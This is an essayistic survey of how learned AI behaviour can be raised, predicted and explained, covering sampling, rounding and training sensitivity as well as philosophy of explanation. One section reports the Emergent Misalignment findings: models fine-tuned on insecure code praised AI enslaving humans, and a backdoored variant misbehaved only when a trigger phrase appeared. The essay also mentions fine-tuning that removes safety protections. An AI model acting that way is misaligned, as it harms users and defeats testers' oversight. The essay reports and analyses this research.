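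Developers today mostly teach skills first, in pre-training, and values afterwards. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, think this order is a historical accident and a dangerous one, because values that arrive late are easy to remove. (Mossakowski and Grass cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed such protections with 340 fine-tuning examples.) Aydin and colleagues would rather bring up a model "much like a child", and they propose five changes to the text it learns from:

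- **A first person.** A single "I" perceives everything. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, comes a sentence in which the "I" mentions reading it today.
- **Lived experience.** Facts appear within episodes. The "I" learns about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land.
- **Social interaction.** The "I" takes part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative.
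- **A sensible order.** Simple definitions of honesty come first, then historical cases of corruption, then difficult dilemmas in journalism or medicine.
- **Values from the start.** The text reflects the chosen values from the first word onward.

An existing language model would rewrite all the training data in this style. The hope is that the new model's values would be tied so closely to its knowledge that nobody could remove the values and keep the knowledge.

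Aydin and colleagues mention encouraging earlier work that used human preferences during pre-training, but they report no experiment of their own and offer the proposal only as an idea to consider. Small models would be enough for a first test. Researchers could train one on ordinary text and another on the rewritten text, then count how many fine-tuning examples it takes to make each behave badly. They would also need a third model, trained on text that the same AI had rewritten without the "I" and the grandfather, because the rewriting would probably remove a lot of nasty material, and that alone might account for the whole improvement.

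The "lived" part might not matter much, because a real grandfather notices what the child has misunderstood and tries again, while the grandfather in the training text says the same thing whatever the model has learned so far. The model is also still trained to predict the next word. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that intuitions from child-rearing may mislead, but reply that humans are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has ever taught values.

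If model raising worked, the developer would have a carefully ordered history to consult when a model did something odd. But the model's values would be hard to study by intervention, because nobody could separate them from its skills. An experimenter who tried to weaken the model's honesty, to see whether honesty had produced an answer, would also damage its knowledge and couldn't tell which change had mattered.

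### Adding rules that a program can check

Drechsler and Plump want to add explicit rules to this upbringing. Each rule has a priority, and a program counts how many rules an action $a$ would break at each priority level $\Pi$:

$$V_\Pi(a) = \sum_{i:\,\pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the priority of rule $i$, and $v_i(a)$ is 1 if action $a$ breaks that rule and 0 if it doesn't. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest level at which their counts differ and picks the action with the lower count. A few rules can be "hard", and the program rejects an action that breaks one of these if any alternative breaks none.

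Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, which breaks a rule at level 100. Lying breaks the rule about truthfulness, at level 50. The program ranks lying above telling the truth, reports that level 100 determined the choice, and still records the lie as a violation. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives. If two actions break equally many rules at every level, the program reports that the rules don't settle the choice. Drechsler and Plump suggest using such cases to write new lessons or new rules.

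This explanation of the program's choice is completely faithful and very easy to follow. But the program receives the judgement that the truth would endanger a life as an input. In a chatbot, a neural network would presumably have to make that judgement, and the rules wouldn't explain how. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a correct program will give the wrong answer if its information about the situation is wrong, and that checking the inside of a large language model in this way is unrealistic at present. They have written a small demonstration program and worked through some scenarios, but they haven't trained a model.

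Mossakowski and Grass prefer to compare AI development to parenting. They say developers should guide an AI system strongly at first, hand over decisions step by step, negotiate with it, and aim for values that it holds as its own. They predict that systems developed this way will be more stable, do less reward hacking, and make better decisions in cases their training didn't cover.

Their practical evidence is correspondence with a system called Cade, which emailed them after they posted an early version of their article, and with its operator. Cade consists of several agents built on Anthropic's Claude. Over about three months, the operator went from approving everything Cade did in the outside world to letting it send emails independently. Cade also keeps a record of when Claude's training overrode its stated positions. The record lists six overrides that went unnoticed during the conversation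 and one case in which Cade kept to its position.

Mossakowski and Grass call this an initial proof of concept. It shows that somebody can run a system this way, but not that the parenting had any effect, because nobody ran the same system under constant supervision for comparison. Most of the evidence is also Cade's description of itself. The operator named the agents the Ego, the Id and the Superego, largely because Freud's terms are so common in the text that language models learn from. A system set up with those names will readily write about inner conflict, whether or not it has any.

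### What a developer can do that a parent can't

*The Curious Case of Developmental Bertology* (Wang, 2020) suggests judging comparisons between brains and networks by their results. A comparison helps science if it leads to predictions that experiments could refute, and helps engineering if it suggests something worth trying.

Wang compares a network's architecture to what a child inherits, and its training to experience. Pre-training is like a long larval stage and fine-tuning like a quick maturation. Aydin and colleagues also treat pre-training as childhood. But Mossakowski and Grass compare pre-training to the structure that nature gives a newborn, and only the later training in values to upbringing. They would therefore class a prejudice that a model picked up in pre-training as inborn, while the other two accounts would class it as learned.

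The comparison cannot settle this, because pre-training has to supply whatever a newborn already has as well as everything a child later learns. Evolution prepared the child's brain before birth, and she is born with a body that gets hungry and people who look after her. A new network usually starts from random weights, so it has to get everything from its training text.

The greatest advantage in explaining a network is that researchers can restart its training. Wang describes research on "winning lottery tickets", small parts of a network that learn unusually well. To find one, researchers train the network, remove the least useful connections, return the remaining weights to their original values and train again, often several times. A living creature can't return to its starting point within one lifetime, and Wang thinks something similar could happen only over many generations.

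Rerunning a network's training lets researchers change one fact about its past and see what follows. Parents, by contrast, can't find out how a daughter would have turned out if the family had never moved house. Cao and Yamins make the same point about evolution. Biologists have only sparse traces of the pressures that shaped an eye, and often have to speculate about which mattered, whereas anyone with the data and computing power can retrain a network with one constraint removed. OpenAI could have settled its goblin inquiry with such a run.

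Researchers can also copy a network partway through training. The closest human equivalent is a pair of identical twins, who start with nearly the same genes but soon have different experiences. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two exact copies of a checkpoint on opposite beliefs about what graders reward, so any systematic difference between the resulting models had to come from the fine-tuning.

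Researchers can also damage the results of one stage of development while leaving those of another alone. Wang did this with BERT, a 2018 language model. Evani Radiya-Dixit and Wang had found that they could fine-tune BERT by switching off some of its pre-trained weights and leaving the others unchanged, so that fine-tuning determined only which weights to keep and their values came from pre-training.

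No one could measure what a child got from her first three years the way Wang measured what a model got from pre-training. Wang rounded the pre-trained values more and more coarsely and fine-tuned the model each time to judge whether two sentences meant the same. The smaller version of BERT scored 0.904 out of a possible 1 with unrounded weights, 0.906 with 8 bits per weight, 0.894 with 4 bits and 0.812 with 2 bits. Several other models also scored exactly 0.8122 at 2 bits, with no variation between runs, which suggests that they had started giving the same answer to every question. For this task, about four bits per weight were enough to hold nearly everything useful the model had learned in pre-training.

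These advantages are large, but mostly developers have them, and even a developer may not want to pay for a second training run to explain one strange behavior.

A child is also easier to explain than a model in some ways. Her parents watched her grow up, so they remember the dog that bit her, and they understand intuitively why a bite would make her afraid of dogs. Someone who reads that a model's reward favoured responses containing "goblin" has no such intuition about what else the model was likely to learn from that reward.

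### What explanations of human lives deliver

Attempts to explain people by their upbringing have had mixed success, so they offer only limited encouragement to anyone who hopes to explain a network by its training. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, which scientists can model well because the relevant part of the world is simple. Researchers can also say a lot about what nearly all children do and about average differences between groups, but they are much worse at explaining why one child turned out differently from another.

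Behaviour geneticists study human development by comparing twins, siblings and adopted children. They have found that genes matter to some extent for almost every trait, and that growing up in the same home often does less to make siblings alike than people used to assume. Genes and a shared home together still leave much of the difference between people unexplained.

In a 2000 article, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer discussed what he called the "gloomy prospect" for explaining the rest. The remaining causes may be individual events, such as an illness or a chance friendship, that follow no system and have small effects that vary from person to person. A biographer might identify some of these causes, but scientists couldn't combine them into a general account of why people differ.

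In the Fragile Families Challenge, many research teams received data that social scientists had collected about thousands of American children from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict outcomes at age fifteen, including the children's school grades and whether their families had faced eviction. Even the best predictions were poor, according to results published in 2020. Complicated machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used a few facts about each family.

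These results concern what people can predict from one set of records, and they don't rule out explaining a particular person's life afterwards. A mother may know quite well that her son's grades fell because he changed schools, but she can't rerun the same year with him at the old school to check.

Networks may also face a gloomy prospect, since the small models that Sindlinger and colleagues studied seemed to learn many facts from weak evidence spread over all their training text. But the difficulty is somewhat different. Some causes of a child's development leave no record, because nobody writes down everything that happens to a child. A network's developers can keep the training data, the order in which the examples appeared and the seed. They can also train many networks with different seeds and measure how much of the variation is due to chance. If a network's tendency has ten thousand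 tiny causes, they may all be recorded, but no explanation short enough to read could mention them all.

The people who want to raise AI like a child make surprisingly little use of research on children. Aydin and colleagues cite none, and Drechsler and Plump cite Turing and work on logic and verification. Mossakowski and Grass do use Freud, Erik Erikson's theory of how identity develops, and Alfie Kohn's book on parenting, but these are theories and advice, not measurements of how much parenting changes a child. None of the three articles discusses behaviour genetics.

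That gap matters because all three proposals assume that the right upbringing reliably produces the right values, and twin and adoption studies give some reason to doubt that this is true of people. But parents control only a small part of what their children experience. A developer could choose every word a model learns from, so the human results may be a poor guide to whether model raising would work.

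## Kinds of unpredictability in learned behaviour

People use "unpredictable" to describe several problems with different causes. A model may surprise even a developer who chose every word of its training text. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and a chess program may play moves that are too clever for people to guess. Fixing the random seed mostly solves the chatbot's inconsistency, but it doesn't make the chess program's moves any easier to guess.

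### Unpredictable to whom?

*Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) uses a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher to show that the same event can be unpredictable to one person and not to another. A woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups, four of which got the milk first. She must not be able to guess the order, but the experimenter has to know it, or the results would mean nothing.

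Eagle calls an event unpredictable for someone if the best prediction method available to her, applied to everything she currently knows, leaves her less than certain that it will happen. The available methods depend on how precisely she can measure the system, how much she can compute, and which theory she uses.

Randomness is then the extreme case, in which knowing the present state $M$ of the system doesn't help at all. If $T$ is her theory, an event $E$ is random for her when

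$$P(E \mid M, T) = P(E \mid T)$$

The weather on a date two years from now may well be random in this sense, but tomorrow's weather isn't, because a fine day today makes a fine day tomorrow more likely. A die that favours six is still random if nothing about the present throw helps predict the result better than the die's usual odds. A chatbot's answer of 42 is random to the user in the same way, however strongly the model favours 42.

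A process is indeterministic if the same complete state could lead to more than one future, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Randomness doesn't require indeterminism, since a tossed coin would be just as hard to predict if physics were deterministic. Chatbots usually get their random draws from a deterministic program that turns a seed into a long list of numbers, so anyone with the seed and the program can work out every draw.

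Unpredictability also differs from opacity. The model that answered 7 to every one of Coronado-Blázquez's English requests was easy to predict, whether or not anyone understood its weights. Any programmer can completely understand a two-line program that simulates a coin toss and still not know what it will return.

It helps to ask separately whether an observer could foresee an output by reasoning and whether she could discover it by running a copy of the system. Eagle calls it "cheating" to run the system itself to find out what it will do, because a prediction ought to be a judgement based on a theory. That rule is reasonable for philosophers of science, but a developer who runs a copy of a chatbot on a dangerous request learns something useful about the chatbot her customers will use.

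Eagle also judges predictability by what a whole scientific community can predict, and gives little importance to what is unpredictable only to one individual. For chatbots, unpredictability to an individual matters more, because the user, the company that runs the servers and a researcher with the weights all have different information about the same output.

### Sampling

The user doesn't have the seed. Even if she knew that the model gave "barking" a probability of 0.665 and predicted it every time, she would be wrong in about a third of cases. The uncertainty grows with the length of the text. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, the chance that the system writes exactly those 20 words is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

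She could still predict the tendency very well. In 1,000 runs "barking" would come up about 665 times, and usually within 30 of that.

Sampling is the easiest source of unpredictability to remove. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users attach a seed to each request, so that they get the same output again even at temperatures above 0. Storing the seed wasn't enough, because computers don't always do the arithmetic behind the probabilities in the same way.

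### Rounding error

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. At this setting the system always picks the word with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding, so the seed shouldn't matter.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. The order of the additions changes the answer, and a language model does an enormous number of additions for every word.

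Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of chip, the number of chips (two or four) and the number of questions processed together. In BF16, a common number format that keeps few digits, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The lengths of its answers to the same problem varied by about 9,200 tokens on average. In FP32, which keeps many more digits, both variations disappeared on that test.

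The 9-point accuracy figure is less serious than it looks because the competition, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Rounding changed many answers without making the model noticeably better or worse at mathematics.

In one pair of runs, the texts matched until the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the other. After that, the model was continuing two different texts. Longer answers have more chances to diverge in this way. If, for illustration, rounding changed one word in a thousand, a 100-word reply would have about a 90% chance of coming out the same, while a 5,000-word reply would have less than a 1% chance.

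In ordinary use, the order of the additions changes mostly because of other customers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number of requests that a server handles together varies, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. The paper disputes the common explanation that the outputs vary because chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical. The server would give the same outputs again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but the output is unpredictable to a user because she can't see anyone else's requests.

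The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports that researchers sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. All the outputs began with the same 102 tokens.

### Numerical chaos

How can an error in the last digit get as far as the choice of a word? Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, followed such errors through two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They took the list of numbers $x$ that represents a prompt at the network's input, shifted it by a small amount $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$, and measured how far the network's last internal state $f$ moved for each unit of shift:

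$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x) \rVert}{\epsilon}$$

Islam and colleagues describe three regimes in the models' behaviour, depending on the size of the shift. In the constant regime, the shift is so small that rounding erases it, and the result is identical to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, larger shifts survive the early layers and set off a cascade of rounding errors. The direction of the shift hardly matters here, because the errors swamp it. In the signal-dominated regime, with a shift as big as 0.1, the network responds much more to some directions than to others, as expected from the mathematics of the ideal network. Using more digits moves the boundaries between the regimes to smaller shifts but doesn't remove them.

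They then tested whether tiny changes to the input could change the top-scoring word. Starting from "The capital of France is", they altered the input until the two leading words had almost equal scores, and tested a fine grid of shifts no bigger than $10^{-8}$ around that point. The top word differed in between 15 and 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points. With a single straight boundary between the two words, it would differ in fewer than 1% of pairs, and if a coin toss chose the word at each point, it would differ in half. Near a tie, the top word therefore changes far more often than it would under a smooth function, but less often than it would by chance.

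But Islam and colleagues created that tie themselves. On unaltered prompts from two standard collections, most of their tiny steps changed nothing. The gap between the two leading scores averaged between 0.54 and 0.98 and barely moved. So the study gives little reason to think that rounding would change the next word after a typical prompt. It also tested only two models, one of them on just 20 prompts.

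Yuan and colleagues provide evidence that this matters in ordinary use. They found that reasoning models often run into near-ties without anyone arranging them. Together, the two studies suggest a plausible explanation, which is that rounding rarely changes a given word, but a long chain of thought contains enough close decisions for one of them to flip. Islam and colleagues also claim that rounding explains why teams of AI agents fail on 23 to 31% of some tasks, but they ran no experiments with agents, and such teams can fail for many other reasons.

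Engineers can largely remove this source too, but the fixes have drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32, which cut the standard deviation in accuracy to less than 0.4 points in their main results. Engineers can instead make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this with a slowdown of 61.5%, and LMSYS reports reducing that to about 34%. A company with millions of users might reasonably decide that its users would rather have faster answers.

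### Sensitivity of training

Sampling and rounding affect the outputs of a network that already exists. Before training, nobody knows exactly which network will come out either.

Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes step by step according to a rule. The state is the list of weights, the rule is the learning algorithm, and the training data are the environment. In many such systems a small difference at the start grows into a large one. Their illustration is the logistic map, which biologists use to model a population:

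$$x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the size of the population in generation $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r$ is its growth rate. With $r = 4$, a population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at about 0.996.

The example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the second population is about one step ahead of the first and was at 0.533 a step earlier. The underlying point still holds, since a small difference doubles at each step on average. Measuring the starting value to one more decimal place therefore extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

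According to Stein and Raidl, small changes in how a network's starting weights are chosen can have large effects on the result of training, though they admit that this depends on what one calls small. They say that the exact weights matter less than the strategy for choosing them, which is usually to draw them at random from some distribution. In work they cite by Glorot and Bengio (2010), changing only the parameters of that distribution changed a network's error rate on new examples by as much as 12 percentage points. He et al. (2015) found a case where a network learned under one strategy but failed to learn under another.

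An engineer picks the strategy deliberately, though, so this isn't quite like the accident of starting at 0.52. Glorot and Bengio also found a reason for the trouble, which is that some strategies leave many neurons on a flat part of their activation curve, where the weights feeding into them hardly change. Knowing this let researchers choose better strategies. Stein and Raidl reply that such guidelines are still rare and that finding the right setting is often guesswork.

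Training is sensitive to data as well. In one experiment, researchers imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the resulting network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. They had designed the alteration to do as much damage as possible, so ordinary noise is much less dangerous. The order of training examples also matters. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network to distinguish triangles, rectangles and ellipses, and its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether it was trained on simpler examples first and for how long.

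Unlike these experiments, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) changed only the seed in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that produces the answer. On the standard test, the 100 models had almost the same accuracy, between 83.6% and 84.8%.

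McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and a model that merely compares the words in the two sentences will get this wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2%. All the models did about equally well on the standard test, so those scores would have been little help in predicting this spread.

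So the training seed affects how the model tends to answer, while the sampling seed affects one output. A user of the 0% model could ask about the doctor and the lawyer in many different wordings and keep getting the wrong answer.

### Is learning the part that people understand?

Lillicrap and Kording argued that people can understand how a network learns even if they can't understand the result. The hundred BERTs suggest that such understanding is enough to predict only some of a network's behaviour. After a few runs, a researcher could have predicted the next model's score on the standard test to within about a point. But for the swapped sentences, a researcher who knew everything about the procedure except the seed could have narrowed the score only to a range of 66 points.

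Mathematicians understand the logistic map in a much stronger sense. They can't forecast a population far ahead, but they know how fast errors grow, and they can prove that with $r = 4$ nearly every population spends about 20% of its time below 0.1. Stein and Raidl report that researchers still struggle to find a similarly useful description for the weights of a realistic network in training. Researchers therefore generalise from experiments, with the usual risks, such as designing an experiment to favour the hoped-for result.

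People understand the rule but lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to predict roughly what will happen without calculating it, and to steer it. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, because a learning process that didn't respond to its data and its own earlier steps would hardly count as learning.

That may be too pessimistic, because many runs together can show a stable pattern even when no single run can be predicted. McCoy and colleagues found such a pattern by repeating the training a hundred times. The obstacle to doing the same with the largest models is money, since almost nobody can afford to train them repeatedly.

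### Unexpected generalisation

Some surprises would occur with any random seed, because people are wrong about what a model will learn from the training examples. In the best-known case, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them about code. In each, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

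The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On eight questions chosen for this test, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways the developer didn't want. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. On a longer list of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the better guide to how widespread the change was.

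A comparison model showed almost no such change. It was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its training examples said they needed the code for a computer security class. What the models learned seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code, which makes some sense in hindsight.

Before publishing, the researchers gave other researchers a long list that mixed the real experimental results with invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence of what experts expected than a survey after publication would be, since people easily convince themselves that they knew all along. But the survey was informal, and respondents rated their surprise rather than estimating probabilities, so we can't tell how unlikely they had thought the results were.

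Later work has made the effect look less like an oddity of one model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. They found misalignment rates of up to 40%, and saw the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters. A version of the original study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. Observers now have a better theory, so someone who plans to fine-tune a model on harmful advice can predict roughly what nobody predicted in 2024, even though the training itself is no simpler.

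OpenAI's goblins, which seem to have spread beyond the one personality whose training rewarded them, are a milder example of the same kind.

Running a copy helps with this source of unpredictability only if testers think of the right questions. A developer who checked the fine-tuned GPT-4o only on programming tasks would have found insecure code and no hostility to humans. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. With the phrase, about half of its answers to the main questions were misaligned, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 without it. The tendency was easy to predict for anyone who knew the phrase, but other testers could have spent weeks on the model and declared it safe.

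### Skill beyond the observer's

In all the cases so far the observer lacks information or a good theory. She might also just not be clever enough. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of such a system.
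2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the system.
4. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

A beginner at chess can't always predict a champion's moves. If she could, she could play those moves herself and would be a champion too. Yampolskiy's examples of this kind of unpredictability include Deep Blue and AlphaZero, programs that play chess or Go better than any human. Their developers didn't know which move would come next, only that it would be an attempt to win.

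The proof rules out predicting every decision, but a beginner can still predict many single ones, for instance when the champion has only one legal move. The third step assumes that the person works unaided. With a copy of the program on an identical computer, she could often know its moves in advance and play them against somebody else without being a grandmaster herself. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance, and claims only that there is a limit to how well they can do it.

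Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the observer, can't be right in general. The paper quotes a passage saying that a system less competent than a person might still be hard to predict if it looked for solutions where people don't. A game-playing program that moves its pieces at random also plays terribly, but nobody can guess its moves.

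Still, a champion's moves and a random program's moves are unpredictable in different ways. Eagle discusses a player who always loses to a much stronger opponent and can foresee only the opponent's most obvious moves. Eagle denies that the opponent's moves are random, partly because the loser can study the game afterwards, see the plan and predict a little better next time. Study does not improve forecasts of a fair coin in this way.

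The measure that Yampolskiy recommends, Bayesian surprise, captures this difference. It compares an observer's beliefs about a system before and after she sees some behaviour $D$:

$$S = \sum_m P(m \mid D) \, \log \frac{P(m \mid D)}{P(m)}$$

Each $m$ is a hypothesis about how the system works. If the observer is already sure that a coin is fair, another toss doesn't change her beliefs, so $S$ is zero, even though she couldn't predict which side would land up. If a sacrifice in chess changes her view of what the player is planning, $S$ is positive. So $S$ measures how much an observer learns from being surprised, rather than unpredictability in general.

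### Foreseeing the win without the moves

The standard reply to arguments like Yampolskiy's is that people can often predict a system's final outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Nobody can list the moves a top chess program will use to beat a beginner, but anyone would expect the program to win. Yampolskiy quotes several writers who make a similar point about far more capable systems, including Nick Bostrom, who expects a superintelligence's values to determine roughly what it turns the world into. According to another passage in the paper, as a program gets more intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

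The same thing happens with much simpler devices. The owner of a thermostat set to 20 degrees can predict that the room will stay at about that temperature, because the thermostat corrects deviations from it. She can do this without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on whether someone leaves the door open.

This reply works when the observer knows the system's goal and knows that the system is good enough to achieve it. Both are clear for a chess program, because programmers defined winning and anyone can look up the program's record, but a chatbot's goals are often in doubt. Before testing their fine-tuned model, Betley and colleagues would have had no reason to describe it as hostile to people, so predicting that it would achieve its goals wouldn't have helped them much.

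How a system reaches its goal may matter too. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state, and that most are unsafe or have bad side effects. In chess the choice is harmless, because nobody cares whether the program wins with a rook or a bishop. But an AI system asked to cut a hospital's costs could succeed in ways that its owners would hate.

Yampolskiy concludes from this that AI can never be 100% safe, but that doesn't follow from the unpredictability of its actions alone. People who can't guess a chess program's next move can still be certain that it will be legal, because the program considers only legal moves. Likewise, a developer could know that a system with no means of sending email will never send one, without knowing what it will do instead. Most of the harms people worry about are harder to rule out this way, because they are much more difficult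 to define than an illegal move.

### The sources compared

More than one of these sources can affect the same output. Betley and colleagues' model gave hostile answers a fifth of the time. Nobody had foreseen this tendency, and sampling helped determine whether a particular user received a hostile answer.

| Source of unpredictability | What the observer lacks | What it mainly affects | What would help her predict |
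|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The seed | Single outputs | Fixing the seed, on software that repeats its arithmetic exactly |
| Rounding error | The order in which the machine adds numbers, which can depend on other users' requests | Single outputs, especially long ones, and scores on small tests | More digits or a fixed order of addition |
| Sensitivity of training | The outcome of a run that nobody has made yet | Tendencies, especially on unusual inputs | Training many copies, or testing the finished one on unusual inputs |
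| Unexpected generalisation | A good theory of what the examples teach | Tendencies far from the training examples | Similar cases from the past, and broad testing with the right questions |
| Superior skill | The ability to find the same actions herself | Single actions, and the route to a goal | Running a copy, or predicting only the outcome when the goal is known |

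## Whether an unpredicted output can still be explained

An engineer who had no idea that a bridge would fail can find the cracked bolt afterwards and explain the collapse. A developer whose chatbot surprises her would like to do the same. If a once-famous thesis about explanation is right, she sometimes can't:

1. An adequate explanation of an event could have served to predict it.
2. Nobody could have predicted some of the outputs of learned systems.
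3. So those outputs have no adequate explanation.

### The symmetry thesis

The first premise comes from a 1948 article by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. They treated an explanation as a logical argument from general laws and particular facts to the conclusion that the event happened. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas gives the example of a cannonball. Newton's laws, together with the ball's speed and the angle of the barrel, determine where it will land. At 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, over level ground and ignoring air resistance, it lands about 1,020 metres away. The same calculation is a prediction before the shot and an explanation after it. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

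The thesis claims both that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim is easy to attack, since a falling barometer is a good reason to predict rain but doesn't explain it. Hempel later left the second claim open but continued to defend the first, which is the only one the argument about learned systems relies on.

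Even if the first premise is true, the argument has a gap. Hempel and Oppenheim asked whether someone could have predicted the event if she had known the explaining facts in time, not whether anyone actually knew them. For example, a user can't predict a chatbot's answer of 42 because she doesn't know the seed, which is one of the facts that explain it. Sampling, rounding, sensitive training, unexpected generalisation and superior skill can all make an output unpredictable to somebody even when it could be predicted from the facts that explain it.

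The second premise would close the gap only if it were about outputs that nobody could predict from any amount of information. If the usual view of quantum physics is right, a company could produce such outputs by choosing words with a device that measures quantum events. The seeded draws that chatbots normally use can be predicted with enough information.

### Floods, lava and ink

Critics in the 1950s disputed the first premise. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that, by its own logic, no one can predict. Michael Scriven found counterexamples in evolutionary biology in a 1959 article.

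Biologists explain survival by fitness, which is a relation between an organism and its surroundings. They can't predict which animals will survive, because they can't predict how the surroundings will change. Suppose a flood covers a dry plain and only the animals that can swim survive. Their ability to swim explains their survival, but before the flood a biologist could have said only that they would probably survive one if it came.

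Hempel's defenders can easily answer that the flood is one of the facts that explain the outcome. Someone who had known about it in time would have expected the swimmers to survive.

Scriven's example of a lava flow is harder to answer. Nobody can list everything that might save an animal from lava, so before the eruption a biologist can say only that the animal will probably die. Once she finds its fossil in the lava, she can be much surer of what killed it than she could have been that it would die, because the death itself is part of the evidence for the explanation.

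People can often explain a learned system's output even when they couldn't have predicted it. Nobody had a list of the conditions in which Gemma 3 27B would rely on the names of a function's inputs, but after the model made an error, renaming the inputs was enough to show that their names were the cause.

Scriven also denied that people need laws to explain things. In his 1962 example, a man explains a stain on the carpet by saying that his knee hit the desk and knocked over the ink bottle. Hardly anyone would doubt his explanation, though the man can't state any laws from which the stain follows. The philosopher Philip Kitcher lists four main objections to Hempel, and the first is that people accept many explanations they can't turn into derivations.

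By the late 1960s, according to Douglas, most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis.

### When the improbable happens

Some laws make an event probable rather than certain. Hempel required an explanation based on such a law to make the event highly probable. For example, penicillin can explain a patient's quick recovery if nearly everyone with that infection who takes penicillin recovers quickly.

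Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a form of brain damage that can develop years after a syphilis infection. Only people with syphilis get paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never do. A doctor will explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, even though she would have been right to predict that he wouldn't get it. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis, because paresis so rarely follows.

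Wesley Salmon thought that high probability was the wrong requirement. A man who takes his wife's birth-control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. For Salmon, a fact $C$ helps explain an event $E$ only if it changes the event's probability, given the background $B$:

$$P(E \mid C, B) \neq P(E \mid B)$$

Syphilis raises the probability of paresis, though that probability remains low. Birth control pills don't change a man's probability of pregnancy, which is zero whether or not he takes them.

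In Peter Railton's 1978 account, the explainer first derives the exact probability of the event from a theory of how the process works, then adds that the event happened. Railton's example is the decay of a uranium nucleus, which is extremely improbable in any short period. If physicists are right that the decay is a matter of chance, there is nothing more to know about why it happened when it did.

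Salmon and Railton accept that the same facts can explain opposite outcomes, a consequence Hempel's rule excludes. If a cross between two pea plants gives each seed a 75% chance of red flowers and a 25% chance of white ones, then in their view the cross explains a white-flowered plant just as well as a red-flowered one.

### A refusal at 49%

Suppose a lender has a language model write one word, "approve" or "refuse", about each loan application. For one applicant, the model gives "approve" a 51% probability and "refuse" 49%. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "approve" if the number is below 0.51. It draws 0.73, so the output is "refuse", and the applicant asks why.

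Nobody can explain this output under Hempel's rule, and nobody could have explained "approve" either, since 51% isn't a high probability. Railton's account allows a good explanation, which describes how the network computed a 49% probability for "refuse" and adds that the computer drew "refuse" this time.

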